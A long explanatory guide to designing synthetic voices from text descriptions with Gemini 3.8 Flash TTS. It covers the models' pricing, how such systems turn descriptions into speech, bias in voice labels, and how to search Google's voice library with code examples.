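# Designing synthetic voices from text descriptions with Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS

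## What Gemini 3.8 TTS is and what it means to design a voice

Text-to-speech (TTS) is software that turns written text into spoken audio. Satellite navigation uses it to give directions, screen readers use it to read web pages to blind people, and some publishers use it for whole audiobooks. The user supplies a script and chooses a voice, and the software returns a recording of that voice reading the script. Until recently, users of Google's Gemini models chose from 30 voices.

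On 23 September 2026 Google announced two models that remove that limit, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS. They offer a far longer list of voices to choose from. They also let a user describe an imaginary speaker in ordinary prose and get back a voice to fit, without supplying a recording. Google calls this voice design. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that Google's examples include a high-energy DJ from Melbourne and a Japanese dragon.

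A TTS model reads aloud the text it is given rather than composing its own. According to Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the 3.8 models treat that text as a verbatim transcript. Google has a separate family of models for conversation, called Live, which take spoken input and generate replies.

### Who is speaking, and how

Imagine two people saying "The last train has gone." Margaret is in her seventies and comes from Glasgow, and her voice is low and a little hoarse. Danny is nineteen and comes from Texas, and his voice is high and clear. Each says the line twice. The first time, they are relieved because they wanted an excuse to stay the night, so they speak slowly and trail off. The second time, they are frightened, so they speak fast and stress "gone" hard. A listener could sort the four recordings into pairs by speaker or by mood.

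The sorting by speaker relies on vocal identity, the qualities of Margaret's voice that stay the same when her mood changes. These include her usual pitch, her accent, her apparent age and her timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices speaking at the same pitch and loudness. Her hoarseness is part of her timbre. The sorting by mood relies on delivery, which includes emotion, pace and which words are stressed. Most of the difference between a relieved Margaret and a frightened one is in prosody, the linguistic term for the rhythm, stress and melody of speech.

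Identity and delivery overlap somewhat. Fright raises Margaret's pitch, though probably not as high as Danny's. A voice's usual pitch is therefore part of its identity, while temporary changes in pitch are part of delivery. Google's instructions also treat pitch as both. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation*, the product page for the models, lists pitch alongside accent, age and texture as traits that a description can set, while the developer guide offers "high pitch, cheerful and excited inflection" as a direction for a single turn of speech. Pace belongs to both as well. Deutscher (2026), in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*, lists it among the things a developer can customise in a voice, but anyone can also speed up for one sentence.

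Even if the distinction between a voice and its delivery is blurred, it shapes how people use these models. A request specifies the script, voice and style separately. The style field holds directions for delivering a whole turn, and Google advises developers to keep age, gender and permanent changes of accent out of it because those belong to the voice. Designing a voice means deciding who the speaker is before deciding how they feel about what they are saying.

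### The two models

Rechis and Cowen (2026) announced the models for Google on 23 September in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*. Google's developer release notes date the models' general availability to 22 September. General availability means that a company considers a product finished and ready for customers to build on, whereas a preview may still change.

Developers can use both models through the Gemini API, which lets their own programs send requests to Google, and through Google AI Studio, a website for trying models. People who don't write code may use them inside other products. Flash TTS works in Gemini Notebook, a research assistant, and Flash-Lite works in Google Vids, a video maker, according to 杨's article *谷歌将文本转语音并入Gemini模型家族* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

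The models' status is not entirely clear, because Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing*, the price list of Google's arm for business customers, still listed both as "Preview" on 27 November. Google Cloud is probably a separate sales channel running behind the others, since 杨 noted at launch that support in Google's enterprise API would follow later.

The two models differ mainly in their intended uses. Google recommends Flash TTS for work where acting and sound quality matter most, such as studio work, complicated dialogue, difficult pronunciations, minority dialects and long narration. It recommends Flash-Lite for producing speech in bulk, for reading text aloud in apps, and for voice agents, the programs that talk with customers over the phone or online. Constantin lists podcasts under Flash TTS, while Google DeepMind gives them as an example of what Flash-Lite is for. The disagreement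 matters little, because both models accept requests in the same format and a developer can switch by changing the model's name. Listeners do not always prefer Flash TTS, the more expensive model. Flash-Lite is ahead in English in the blind comparisons that Google DeepMind publishes.

Google charges by the token, and Google Cloud counts 25 tokens per second of audio, so an hour of speech is 90,000 tokens. At the current price of $9 per million audio tokens, an hour from Flash TTS costs 81 cents. An hour from Flash-Lite, at $6 per million, costs 54 cents. The script adds about a cent. These are introductory rates, and both models will double in price on 1 January 2027. The Gemini API's price page also lists one set of rates up to 31 December and another after it, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation.

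Tokens also limit the length of a recording. Google DeepMind gives a limit of 64,000 output tokens for a single request, or about 43 minutes of speech. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview* gives a limit of 16,384 tokens, or 11 minutes, for the preceding model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. Constantin reports that the new models support audio lasting hours. On these figures, audio that long must be joined together from several requests.

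| | 3.8 Flash TTS | 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 3.1 Flash TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million audio tokens, to 31 December 2026 | $9 | $6 | $20 |
| Price per million audio tokens, from 1 January 2027 | $18 | $12 | $20 (no change listed) |
| Price per million text tokens | $0.50, then $1 | $0.50, then $1 | $1 |
| Cost of an hour of speech | $0.81, then $1.62 | $0.54, then $1.08 | $1.80 |
| Longest recording from one request | about 43 minutes | about 43 minutes | about 11 minutes |

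Even after the increase, then, the better of the new models will cost slightly less than the one it improves on.

The other practical difference is language coverage, though the published numbers vary. Google DeepMind gives "over 100 languages" without separating the models. Google's developer guide gives over 130 for Flash TTS and over 100 for Flash-Lite, and Deutscher reported exact launch figures of 130 and 101. These numbers are compatible if "over 100" is a minimum for both models. Google DeepMind's page is newer (20 November, against 27 October for the guide), but the guide is more specific and lists every language.

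That list has 132 entries for Flash TTS and 103 for Flash-Lite. Both counts slightly overstate the number of languages, since Chinese, Kashmiri and a few others appear twice, once for each script. The gap between the models matters more than the totals because Flash-Lite lacks Swedish, Finnish, Thai and Swahili, among others. Anyone producing speech in those languages needs Flash TTS, whatever their budget. Ukrainian and Urdu aren't listed for either model.

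### Four sources of a voice

Every speaker in a request needs a voice, and Google offers four ways to get one.

- The 30 original voices have names such as Kore and Puck and one-word labels such as "Firm" and "Upbeat".
- The wider voice library adds roughly 2,000 more ready-made voices, which a user can search by language, accent and other traits.
- Voice design creates a new synthetic voice from a written description and saves it under an identifier that begins with `voice_`, so that later requests can call it up again.
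- Voice replication, Google's name for voice cloning, copies a particular person's voice from a recording, with that person's recorded consent.

Much of the press noticed the larger voice library. Loupia (2026), in *Gemini 3.8*, describes the release as a jump from 30 voices to more than 2,000, and Willison (2026) loaded 2,089 of them in *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground*, a small web tool he built on launch day. But users of a larger library are still choosing from existing voices. The more fundamental change is easier to see from what the previous model could do.

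### What Gemini 3.1 could not do

Google launched Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS as a preview on 15 April 2026. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, promoted control over style, pacing and accent, and eWeek's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* reported support for more than 70 languages. Developers could make any of the 30 voices whisper or hurry, but they could control only the delivery, because the set of voices was fixed. The developer guide's feature table is blank for 3.1 under both voice design and voice replication.

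The script and the direction also went in the same piece of text. A sample request for 3.1, which was still in Google's guide a week after the new release, reads "Say cheerfully: Have a wonderful day!" The model had to separate the instruction in the first two words from the line to be spoken. In the 3.8 version, the text is only "Have a wonderful day!", and "cheerful and friendly" goes in the style field. The new models may therefore read the instructions aloud if developers send their old requests unchanged.

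To get a character from the older models, people added an "Audio Profile" of several paragraphs, or a set of "Director's Notes", to the script. For Margaret in the earlier example, they could take Kore and ask for someone older, hoarser and Glaswegian. The result was in effect Kore imitating Margaret, and the model had to produce that imitation afresh for each request. Google now tells developers to replace those paragraphs with a designed voice, which they create once and then refer to by its identifier. The same writing skill now goes into creating the speaker, and the style field can often stay empty.

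### Which model designs the voice

Google's pages are inconsistent about whether both Flash TTS and Flash-Lite support voice design. Google DeepMind's product page has a footnote limiting the feature to "Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS only," but Google's developer guide lists it for both models. Reporters also differed at launch, with Constantin attributing the feature to Flash TTS alone and Deutscher attributing it to both.

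A later release suggests how both pages could be right. On 4 November Google added voice remixing, which makes a new voice by altering an existing one. According to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a developer creates the remixed voice with Flash TTS, and either model can then speak with it. Opper, a service that passes developers' requests on to Google and other providers, documents that designed voices made with Flash TTS also work on Flash-Lite. So the footnote is probably about making a voice, and the guide's tick for Flash-Lite is probably about using one. This is an inference, because Google doesn't explain the footnote, and Flash-Lite may also accept descriptions. Creating the voice with Flash TTS is safe under either reading, and developers can still use Flash-Lite for the speech to avoid paying Flash TTS prices.

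A designed voice is less portable outside this pair of models. Opper warns that it will not work with the versions of these models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. Gemini 4 Live, the conversational model that Google released on 2 December 2026, accepts library voices and, for some customers, replicated voices. It does not support designed voices, according to Releasebot.

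## How a written description becomes a voice

Google has published little about how its models turn a description into a voice. According to Google's developer guide, developers receive a sample recording and an identifier for each designed voice. The guide's one remark about training is that the 3.8 models learned to "anchor on the audio reference first". Reference audio is a recording of the voice a speech model should produce. The remark presumably means that the recording takes precedence when it conflicts with the written directions.

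Google appears not to have published the architecture of Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. AI companies usually describe a model's design, training and limits in a short document called a model card. Google links to one from its page for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, but searches in early December 2026 found none for the 3.8 speech models. The card with the most similar name, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), covers a model that accepts audio but outputs only text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) describes a speech translator built on Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS is probably also a general-purpose Gemini model that Google adapted to produce sound, but this is an inference from its name and from related models.

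Other developers have explained their methods in more detail. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of speech models from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the models, which anyone can download, creates voices from descriptions. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) covers a later system from the same team, which came first in a blind listening ranking in July, though its lead was within the margin of error. But the Qwen3-TTS report describes each step of a method that Gemini may also use.

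### Matching recordings with descriptions

A model can learn to turn the word "hoarse" into a hoarse voice only if its developers train it on hoarse voices labeled with that word or a similar one. They need recordings, transcripts, and descriptions of how the speakers sounded. Recordings are plentiful. Hu and colleagues used more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. Descriptions are much scarcer, because people who publish recordings rarely describe how the speaker sounds.

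In 2023, Guo and colleagues presented PromptTTS, an earlier system that takes a written description along with the script. Lyth and King published the method behind another system, Parler-TTS, in 2024. They used synthetic annotations, which are descriptions produced by software. Software can measure a recording's average pitch and the speaker's pace, and a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, can guess at gender or accent. Software can then easily turn the results into a sentence such as "A woman with a low voice and a Scottish accent speaks slowly." This method can describe far more recordings than people could by hand, but it also repeats the classifier's mistakes on the same scale.

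Hu and colleagues do not explain how they matched descriptions to recordings, and neither does Google. Google's descriptions of the ready-made voices in its library include labels for accent, gender, pitch and persona. It may have used similar labels in training, but it has not said so.

### Turning speech into tokens

By default, Gemini's speech models return audio with 24,000 samples per second, each a number that records the sound wave at one instant. A language model predicts the next item in a sequence, and making 24,000 predictions for every second of speech would be slow and give mistakes many chances to build up. Most current systems therefore convert speech into speech tokens, which are numbers from a fixed list that each stand for a short piece of sound.

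Qwen's voice-design model divides speech into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 per second. It represents each frame with 16 tokens, each of which can take 2,048 values. One token mainly records what the speaker is saying, while the other 15 record how it sounds, including timbre and prosody. The first of these 15 gives a rough approximation of the sound, and each later token reduces the remaining error.

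If Margaret takes 1.6 seconds to say "The last train has gone," her sentence becomes 20 frames of 16 tokens each, or 320 tokens. Each token is one of 2,048 values and takes 11 bits to store. At 12.5 frames per second, a second of her speech therefore takes 12.5 × 16 × 11 = 2,200 bits, while a second of uncompressed audio in Gemini's default format takes 384,000 bits.

Compression this heavy could easily lose the speaker's identity. To check, Hu and colleagues converted 2,620 English recordings into tokens and back, then used speaker embeddings to measure how much each voice had changed. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a neural network computes from a recording. Developers train the network to give similar lists to recordings of the same person and different lists to recordings of different people. A standard way to compare two lists is cosine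 similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The Qwen tokens scored 0.95, while six other sets of speech tokens scored between 0.82 and 0.87. So the tokens preserve most of what the network uses to recognise a speaker, and Margaret's voice should still be recognisable.

The Qwen team also built a version with 25 frames per second and only one token per frame. Google Cloud bills for audio at the same rate of 25 tokens per second. This may mean that Gemini represents speech similarly, but a company can bill in any unit it chooses.

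A model can also generate speech without separate speech tokens. Hume AI, which sells speech models with voice design, describes one such system, TADA, on its page *Model Architecture*. TADA matches each piece of text with one set of continuous measurements of the sound. Because the speech sequence is no longer than the text, 2,048 of TADA's tokens cover about 700 seconds of speech, compared with about 70 seconds in conventional systems. Google's publications don't rule out a similar approach for Gemini.

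### Generating the speech

Once speech is represented as a sequence of tokens, a language model can generate it much as it generates text. Hu and colleagues built Qwen3-TTS on Qwen3, a family of models already trained on text. The description goes before the script, and the model generates speech tokens that are likely given both.

Starting from a text model helps with voice design because the model can use what it learned from text to interpret unfamiliar descriptions. If a user asks for a retired trawler captain, perhaps no recording in the training data had that description, but a text model has learned that trawler captains are usually older and work outdoors in bad weather. It can connect the request to words that did appear in the descriptions, such as "elderly" and "gruff". To help the model follow complicated descriptions, Hu and colleagues also switched on what they call a "thinking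 pattern" at random during training.

The mathematics is the same as for text. Call the description *d*, the script *s*, and the frames of speech *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ. The probability of a whole recording is then a product:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *d*, *s*) = P(*x*₁ | *d*, *s*) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *d*, *s*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, *d*, *s*)

Each term on the right is the probability of one frame, given the description, the script and the speech so far. The software typically picks a frame at random, favouring the more probable ones, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In Qwen3-TTS, the main model predicts each frame's content token, and an extra module predicts the 15 tokens for its sound.

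A separate neural network, the decoder, then turns the frames into a sound wave. It needs only the current and earlier frames, so it can start before the model has finished the sentence. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the first piece of audio was ready in about a tenth of a second.

They also tested how well the voices fit their descriptions, using a benchmark called InstructTTSEval. It gives three scores, which they explain as accuracy on particular attributes (APS), consistency between description and speech (DSD), and precision of the response (RP). These are the English results for some of the systems they compared:

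| System | APS | DSD | RP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptTTS | 64.3 | 47.2 | 31.4 |
| Parler-TTS (large) | 60.0 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Hume | 83.0 | 75.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-TTS voice design | 82.9 | 82.4 | 68.4 |

The early systems did much better on particular attributes than on the other two measures. Qwen3-TTS roughly matches Hume on attributes and scores higher on the other two, though its lowest score is still only 68.4. Hu and colleagues also report higher scores for two Gemini models, including 93.8 for consistency. But those models are older than Gemini 3.8 and were changing the style of an existing voice, which is a different task, so their scores don't show how well the new models design voices.

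### Why one description fits many voices

Even a model that followed every description perfectly would have many voices to choose from for each one. Qwen's developer guide lists traits that a description can set, including three options for gender, five age bands, three levels of pitch and three of pace, which together make 135 combinations. If the world's eight billion people were spread evenly among them, each combination would fit about 60 million people. Adding one of the guide's seven vocal characteristics, such as "hoarse" or "mellow", would still leave more than eight million. Qwen warns that "Female voice", which sets only gender, is too broad on its own.

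A longer description narrows the range of possible voices but can't specify exactly one, because ordinary words for voices are imprecise. *Perceptually Grounded Modeling and Modification of Speaker Identity* (Netzorg, 2026), a Berkeley doctoral thesis, contrasts labels such as "masculine" or "old", which are too general to specify a voice, with speaker embeddings, which are much more detailed but consist of numbers people can't interpret. Someone designing Margaret's voice can say that she is a little hoarse, but has no everyday words for exactly how hoarse, or for the many other ways her voice differs from her sister's.

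The model fills in whatever the description leaves out, partly by chance. Suppose a developer asks twice for Margaret, a slightly hoarse woman in her seventies from Glasgow, using the same description and script. In the first run, the opening frames happen to sound slightly nasal. Every later frame depends on the ones before it, and in the training data a person who starts a sentence with a nasal voice nearly always finishes it with one, so the rest of the recording continues in that voice. In the second run, the opening frames happen to be deeper and smoother, and the recording sounds like a different woman who also fits the description.

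This variety helps someone find the right voice. Qwen advises developers who dislike the preview to create a new voice. Gemini probably also produces a different speaker each time, since speech models usually involve this kind of randomness, but Google's guide does not cover this.

### Making a voice reusable

An audiobook needs the same voice for Margaret in every chapter, and sending the description again would probably produce a different one. Once the developer has found the right voice, they therefore keep a recording of it and use that as reference audio from then on.

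Qwen3-TTS can copy a voice from a reference recording in two ways. It can compute a speaker embedding from the recording and generate new speech to match, or it can take the recording and its transcript as an example and continue with the new script as though the same person were still talking. Hu and colleagues found that working from an example preserves prosody better, while an embedding allows copying in real time. They report that three seconds of speech are enough to copy a voice.

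In the released family of models, the voice-design model follows descriptions and the basic models copy voices, but neither does both. Someone using the downloadable versions can therefore design Margaret with the voice-design model and give a sample of her voice to a basic model, which copies it as it would a recording of a real person.

Gemini probably does something similar internally. Google tells developers to rely on the "voice reference" to keep a voice stable, and it supplies a sample with every designed voice. It also stores designed and replicated voices under the same kind of identifier, and both count toward the same project limit. Replicated voices come from recordings, so the simplest explanation is that Google treats a designed voice's sample as a recording too. It might store the audio itself, or tokens or an embedding computed from it.

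A voice made with Flash TTS also works on Flash-Lite, which fits this explanation because two models can easily use the same recording. Qwen's own online service, however, requires developers creating a voice to name the model that will speak with it, and the voice fails with any other model. Perhaps Qwen stores something that only one model can use, but the restriction could also be a commercial or technical choice unrelated to the voice.

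A reference recording captures how a person is speaking as well as who they are. Netzorg found that speaker embeddings vary with a speaker's emotion. In another test, three people deliberately changed how they spoke, and their embeddings overlapped considerably. If the sample of Margaret comes from a scene where she is frightened, some of that tension may carry over into later recordings. A calm sample is probably safer for a character with many moods.

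A voice can still change after a recording has started, because the software generates it anew in every frame. Google DeepMind acknowledges that voices in its speech translator may shift after long pauses or change gender.

### Rare accents and unusual combinations

Some descriptions are harder to satisfy than others, mostly because of what the training data contains. Even five million hours of speech includes little that matches a description combining several uncommon traits. As an invented but not extreme example, suppose that one hour in 1,000 has a Glaswegian speaker, one in 20 has a speaker over seventy, and one in 50 has a hoarse speaker. If the traits are independent, one hour in a million has all three, so the entire collection contains five hours of speakers like Margaret.

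A model can combine traits that never occurred together in its training data. For example, it can learn a Glaswegian accent from younger speakers and hoarseness from people elsewhere. This works less well when traits usually occur together in the data. If most of the Glaswegian speakers were comedians, the model would have few chances to learn which parts of their speech come from Glasgow and which come from performing comedy. It might then give a quiet Glaswegian grandmother a comedian's timing.

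Labels can make the shortage worse. An annotator or classifier that doesn't recognise a Glaswegian accent may label it "Scottish" or just "British". The model can't learn from those recordings what "Glaswegian" means, so a request for the accent would probably produce a more general Scottish voice. This may also be true of Gemini, but Google has not described its training labels.

Later stages of training may also favour common voices. After the first pass through the five million hours, Hu and colleagues continued training on higher-quality recordings, which reduced errors caused by noisy ones. If a rare dialect survives mainly in old interviews and amateur recordings, selecting for quality could remove much of it. They then adjusted the model using people's preferences between samples. If raters prefer clear, familiar voices, this would push the model towards those voices, even when the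 description calls for something else. Hu and colleagues do not report whether either stage had this effect, and it is unclear whether Google trains its models in the same way.

### What a model learns from labels

Labels often record a listener's impression of the speaker rather than a fact about the speaker. Google's guide describes gender in its voice library as "perceived", with the options female, male and neutral. Impressions are a sensible basis for voice design because users want a voice that sounds a particular way to other listeners. But impressions also reflect what listeners expect people of a certain age, gender or region to sound like.

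Age is one example of how this can distort what a model learns about a group. Netzorg collected guesses about the ages of speakers in two sets of recordings. The guesses rose with the speakers' real ages, but they varied widely and were too close to the middle of the range. If a model were trained with guesses like these as labels, an eighty-year-old with a strong, clear voice might be labelled sixty. The recordings labelled "eighty" would come mainly from people with the shaky or hoarse voices that listeners associate with old age. The model would learn that eighty-year-olds sound frail, even if many of those in its training data do not.

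Regional accents could have the same problem. Listeners easily identify a Texan with a heavy drawl, but may label one with a slight accent simply as American. "Texan" would then come to mean a heavy drawl, and Danny, a nineteen-year-old from Dallas, might end up with an exaggerated accent. Broad categories also lose detail. Qwen's guide labels everyone 55 and over "elderly", so a woman who still works and her mother in a nursing home fall into the same group.

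Descriptions can also link groups of people with particular jobs. Qwen's examples of good descriptions include a lively young woman for introducing fashion products and a calm middle-aged man for news or documentaries. These examples are guidance for users and may be unrelated to the training data. But if the training descriptions had similar pairings, a request for "a documentary narrator" would tend to produce a man's voice unless the user specified otherwise. This is a prediction from how the method works, not a measured result for Qwen3-TTS or Gemini.

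Sometimes the user wants a stereotype. For Google's example of a Japanese dragon, the model presumably relies on how actors play dragons and how people write about them, since there are no recordings of real ones. Stereotypes become a problem when someone wants an ordinary person and gets a caricature.

Netzorg's research suggests one way to avoid this: describe the sound instead of the type of person. Speech therapists and voice teachers use terms such as breathiness, roughness, strain and resonance, and Netzorg found that people without training can reliably hear these qualities. Nine of these qualities were enough to capture useful information about a speaker's identity, gender and age. Netzorg then built a system that changes a voice by adjusting the qualities directly, without a word like "elderly". A system that uses written descriptions can benefit only if it has learned what the terms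 mean, and "breathy" probably appears in far more training descriptions than "resonance".

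## Finding a ready-made voice in the library

It makes sense to search Google's voice library first, even for someone who expects to end up designing a voice. Users can listen to a library voice immediately, and it doesn't take up one of the limited slots that Google gives each project for custom voices. Someone who writes a description has to wait for the model to generate a voice, which may sound like a caricature or the wrong person.

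ElevenLabs, a speech company that competes with Google, gives its customers similar advice. *Voice design*, its guide to its version of the feature, presents design as an option for when its library lacks the right voice, and warns that quality can vary with the prompt. Part of this reasoning may not apply to Gemini, because ElevenLabs considers its best clones of real speakers, some of which are in its library, more consistent than its designed voices, and Google's guide contains no such ranking.

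Gemini's ready-made voices are easier to use for dialogue. According to Google's developer guide, one request can produce a conversation between two speakers only if both have ready-made voices. Developers who want Margaret and Danny to talk in designed voices must generate each turn separately and join the audio clips.

### The 30 original voices

Google named nearly all of its original voices after stars and moons, so the names don't help in choosing one. Each voice has a one-word label. The developer guide doesn't give the voices' genders, but a Google Cloud list with the same 30 names does. That list predates the 3.8 models.

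| Gender | Voices and labels |
|---|---|
| Female (14) | Achernar (Soft), Aoede (Breezy), Autonoe (Bright), Callirrhoe (Easy-going), Despina (Smooth), Erinome (Clear), Gacrux (Mature), Kore (Firm), Laomedeia (Upbeat), Leda (Youthful), Pulcherrima (Forward), Sulafat (Warm), Vindemiatrix (Gentle), Zephyr (Bright) |
| Male (16) | Achird (Friendly), Algenib (Gravelly), Algieba (Smooth), Alnilam (Firm), Charon (Informative), Enceladus (Breathy), Fenrir (Excitable), Iapetus (Clear), Orus (Firm), Puck (Upbeat), Rasalgethi (Informative), Sadachbia (Lively), Sadaltager (Knowledgeable), Schedar (Even), Umbriel (Easy-going), Zubenelgenubi (Casual) |

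Some of these labels, such as "Gravelly" and "Breathy", describe timbre. Others, such as "Upbeat" and "Casual", describe a manner that a developer could ask any of the voices to adopt. Only "Youthful" and "Mature" refer to age, and none refers to an accent. The only "Gravelly" voice is a man's. Judging by the labels, the closest match for Margaret is Gacrux, a female voice labeled "Mature".

Scenario, a company that hosts other developers' models, still offers only these 30 preset voices with Gemini 3.8, in 24 combinations of language and region, according to its help page *Gemini TTS*. Anyone who needs the wider library may want to check that their service provides it.

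### How large the wider library is

Published figures for the library's size differ by more than a factor of two. Constantin reported more than 2,000 ready-made voices at launch, and Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, attributes the same figure to Google's announcement. Google DeepMind uses both "over a thousand" and "thousands" on a single page. A month after launch, the developer guide still referred to only "hundreds" of voices beyond the original 30.

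Willison loaded 2,089 voices on launch day, which settles most of the question of the library's size. Google's listing includes the user's saved custom voices, but a project can hold at most 200, so at least 1,889 of the voices he loaded were ready-made. "More than 2,000" is therefore probably right, while "over a thousand" is true but understates the number. "Hundreds" is far too low, perhaps because someone at Google wrote it before the library was finished.

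For a user with a particular speaker in mind, the number of voices in the right language matters more than the total, and a search can exhaust them quickly. Loupia describes the library as covering more than 100 languages, which is about 20 voices per language on average. Google sorts voices into three genders and three levels of pitch, so if the 20 were spread evenly, each combination would have about two. English presumably has many more than its share, which would leave other languages with fewer.

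The library also divides some languages by region. Constantin's examples are Mexican Spanish, Quebec French and Scots English. An accent is hard to add afterwards, and the style field isn't meant for that, so Google advises developers to choose a regional voice or design one. A company recording announcements for the Montreal metro should therefore start with a Quebec voice rather than try to change a Parisian voice's accent.

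### The search filters

People can browse, filter and listen to the library on the Google AI Studio website. Developers can also search it from their own programs through the Voices endpoint, an address for such requests that Google released together with the two models. It accepts these filters:

| Filter | What it selects | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| `language_code` | Language, usually with a country | `en-GB`, `en-US` |
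| `region_code` | Country or larger region | `GB`, `US` |
| `accent` | Regional accent | `British`, `American` |
| `gender` | Gender as listeners perceive it | `female`, `male`, `neutral` |
| `pitch` | Pitch class | `low`, `medium`, `high` |
| `persona` | Manner or type of character | `Narrator`; `Warm, Friendly` |
| `contexts` | Kind of work the voice suits | `Audiobook`, `Conversational`, `News` |
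| `type` | Where the voice came from | `prebuilt`, `prompted`, `replicated` |
| `search` | Text in the voice's name or description | `warm` |

Most of the filters accept several values at once. Extra values within one filter widen the search, because a voice needs to match only one of them. Extra filters narrow it, because a voice has to satisfy them all. Google's own sample search asks for:

(US English *or* British English) *and* female *and* (medium *or* low pitch) *and* (audiobook *or* conversational) *and* "warm"

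Adding Australian English to the first bracket could only lengthen the list of results. Adding a persona filter could only shorten it.

The language filter ignores case but otherwise requires an exact match, so a search for `en` should miss every voice that Google has filed under `en-GB`. The region filter is useful for countries with several languages. `CA` should find Canadian voices in both English and French, whereas `fr-CA` is the standard code for Canadian French alone. Neither filter can single out Scottish voices, because Scotland shares the code `GB` with the rest of the United Kingdom, so finding one requires the accent filter or the free-text search.

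Free text is the most flexible filter and the easiest to misuse. It matches an exact run of letters, so "male" also finds every description containing "female", and "old" finds "bold" and "golden". A search for "hoarse" misses a voice that Google describes as "husky". A two-word search finds only descriptions where those words appear next to each other in the same order. Each request takes only one search text, so trying "hoarse", "husky" and "raspy" requires three requests.

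The list has no filters for age or timbre. Margaret is in her seventies and a little hoarse, and users can search for those traits only if Google mentioned them in a persona label or description.

### A search for Margaret

Suppose a small publisher is making an audiobook in which Margaret tells the story. The casting brief reads: "Woman in her seventies, from Glasgow. Low voice, slightly hoarse. Dry sense of humour. Must be pleasant to listen to for nine hours."

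The first job is to sort the brief into what the filters can find and what they can't. Gender, pitch, accent and the kind of work all have filters. Her age and hoarseness don't, so the producer will have to listen for them. Her humour is mostly a matter of delivery, so it shouldn't decide the search at all. In Python, the request could look like this:

```python
from google import genai

client = genai.Client()

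response = client.voices.list(
    language_code=["en-GB"],
    accent=["Scottish", "Scots"],
    gender=["female"],
    pitch=["low"],
    contexts=["Audiobook"],
    type_=["prebuilt"],
)

for voice in response.voices or []:
    print(voice.id, voice.display_name, voice.accent, voice.description)
```

Google's guide gives examples of accent labels but no full list, so the accent filter includes two plausible values. "Glaswegian" would be closer to the brief but is probably too specific for a label. Setting the type to `prebuilt` leaves out the publisher's own saved voices, which would otherwise be listed first. The last two lines print each voice's identifier, name, accent and description.

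A search with six filters may well return no voices. The producer should then drop the least important filters first, and `contexts` is an obvious one to start with. It records what Google thinks a voice is good for, but a voice recommended for conversation may also read a novel well.

The next filter is pitch, and Google doesn't explain whether "low" means low for a woman or low for any speaker. If it means low for any speaker, very few women's voices will qualify, even if they sound deep to a listener. Changing the filter to `["low", "medium"]` avoids the problem.

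If there is still nothing, the fault may lie in the labels rather than the library. Google might file its Scots English voices under an accent label that the producer hasn't guessed, or under a language code other than `en-GB`. A broader request avoids both filters:

```python
response = client.voices.list(
    gender=["female"],
    search="scot",
    type_=["prebuilt"],
)
```

The fragment "scot" matches "Scots", "Scottish" and "Scotland". It would also match "mascot", but anyone reading the results can skip irrelevant voices.

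The producer should not relax the accent requirement. A Surrey voice of the right age and pitch would still be wrong for Margaret, and the style field is a poor tool for making it Glaswegian.

Someone who expects to cast many characters may prefer to download the whole catalogue. Google returns 50 voices per request by default and up to 1,000 if asked, so three requests of the maximum size are enough for all 2,089 voices. They can then sort the voices in a spreadsheet, search for several synonyms at once, and see which accents and personas Google uses as labels.

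A sensible way to compare the candidates is to have each voice read the same paragraph from the book with the style field empty. Google also recommends leaving that field empty when starting with any new script. Having ten voices read for 15 seconds each would cost about 3 cents with Flash TTS at the current list price. Willison paid more than that price implies, 2.74 cents for 78 seconds, but at his rate the test would still cost only about 5 cents.

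At this stage the producer should reject voices only for faults that direction can't fix. A voice that sounds thirty will probably sound thirty in every chapter, but one that sounds too cheerful can stay on the shortlist because a director can make it less cheerful.

### When to design a voice instead

People will probably give up on the library most often because they need a combination of traits it lacks. It may have voices of Scottish women, elderly women and hoarse women, but no voice with all three traits. Voice design may be able to create one, but a combination missing from the library may also be rare in the training data, so the designed voice is worth listening to carefully too.

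Google's remixing feature changes the timbre, pitch, pace or accent of an existing voice, so a library voice that is almost right can still be useful. For example, starting with a Scottish woman's voice that sounds twenty years too young might be better than designing one from scratch.

Another reason to design a voice is exclusivity. Every developer with access to the library can use the same voices, so a company that chooses one for its brand may later hear it in a competitor's advertisement. The risk is probably greatest with the original 30, which have been available for longer and are the only choice on services like Scenario. Kore and Puck are especially likely to be reused because Google uses them throughout its sample code, which developers tend to copy. A designed voice belongs to the project that created it. Another developer could still get a similar voice from a similar description,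 but an exact match is unlikely because so many voices fit the same words.

Some characters who aren't human may also need a new voice, but others can use an existing one. Willison demonstrated his tool with two pelicans, Gus and Pearl, arguing about whether to move to another pier. He used Puck for Gus and Kore for Pearl, with delivery notes such as "excited and gossipy". The joke works because the pelicans talk like ordinary neighbours. Google's Japanese dragon is different because listeners expect a dragon to sound larger and stranger than a person. Even then, the persona filter is worth trying first, because the library includes character types.

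A character who will also hold live conversations may need a library voice, even if a designed one would suit the part better, because designed voices don't work with Google's newest conversational model, according to release notes collected by Releasebot. A museum that wants the same dragon to narrate its audio guide and answer children's questions would have to choose the dragon's voice from the library or accept a different voice for each role.

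## Writing the description and creating the voice

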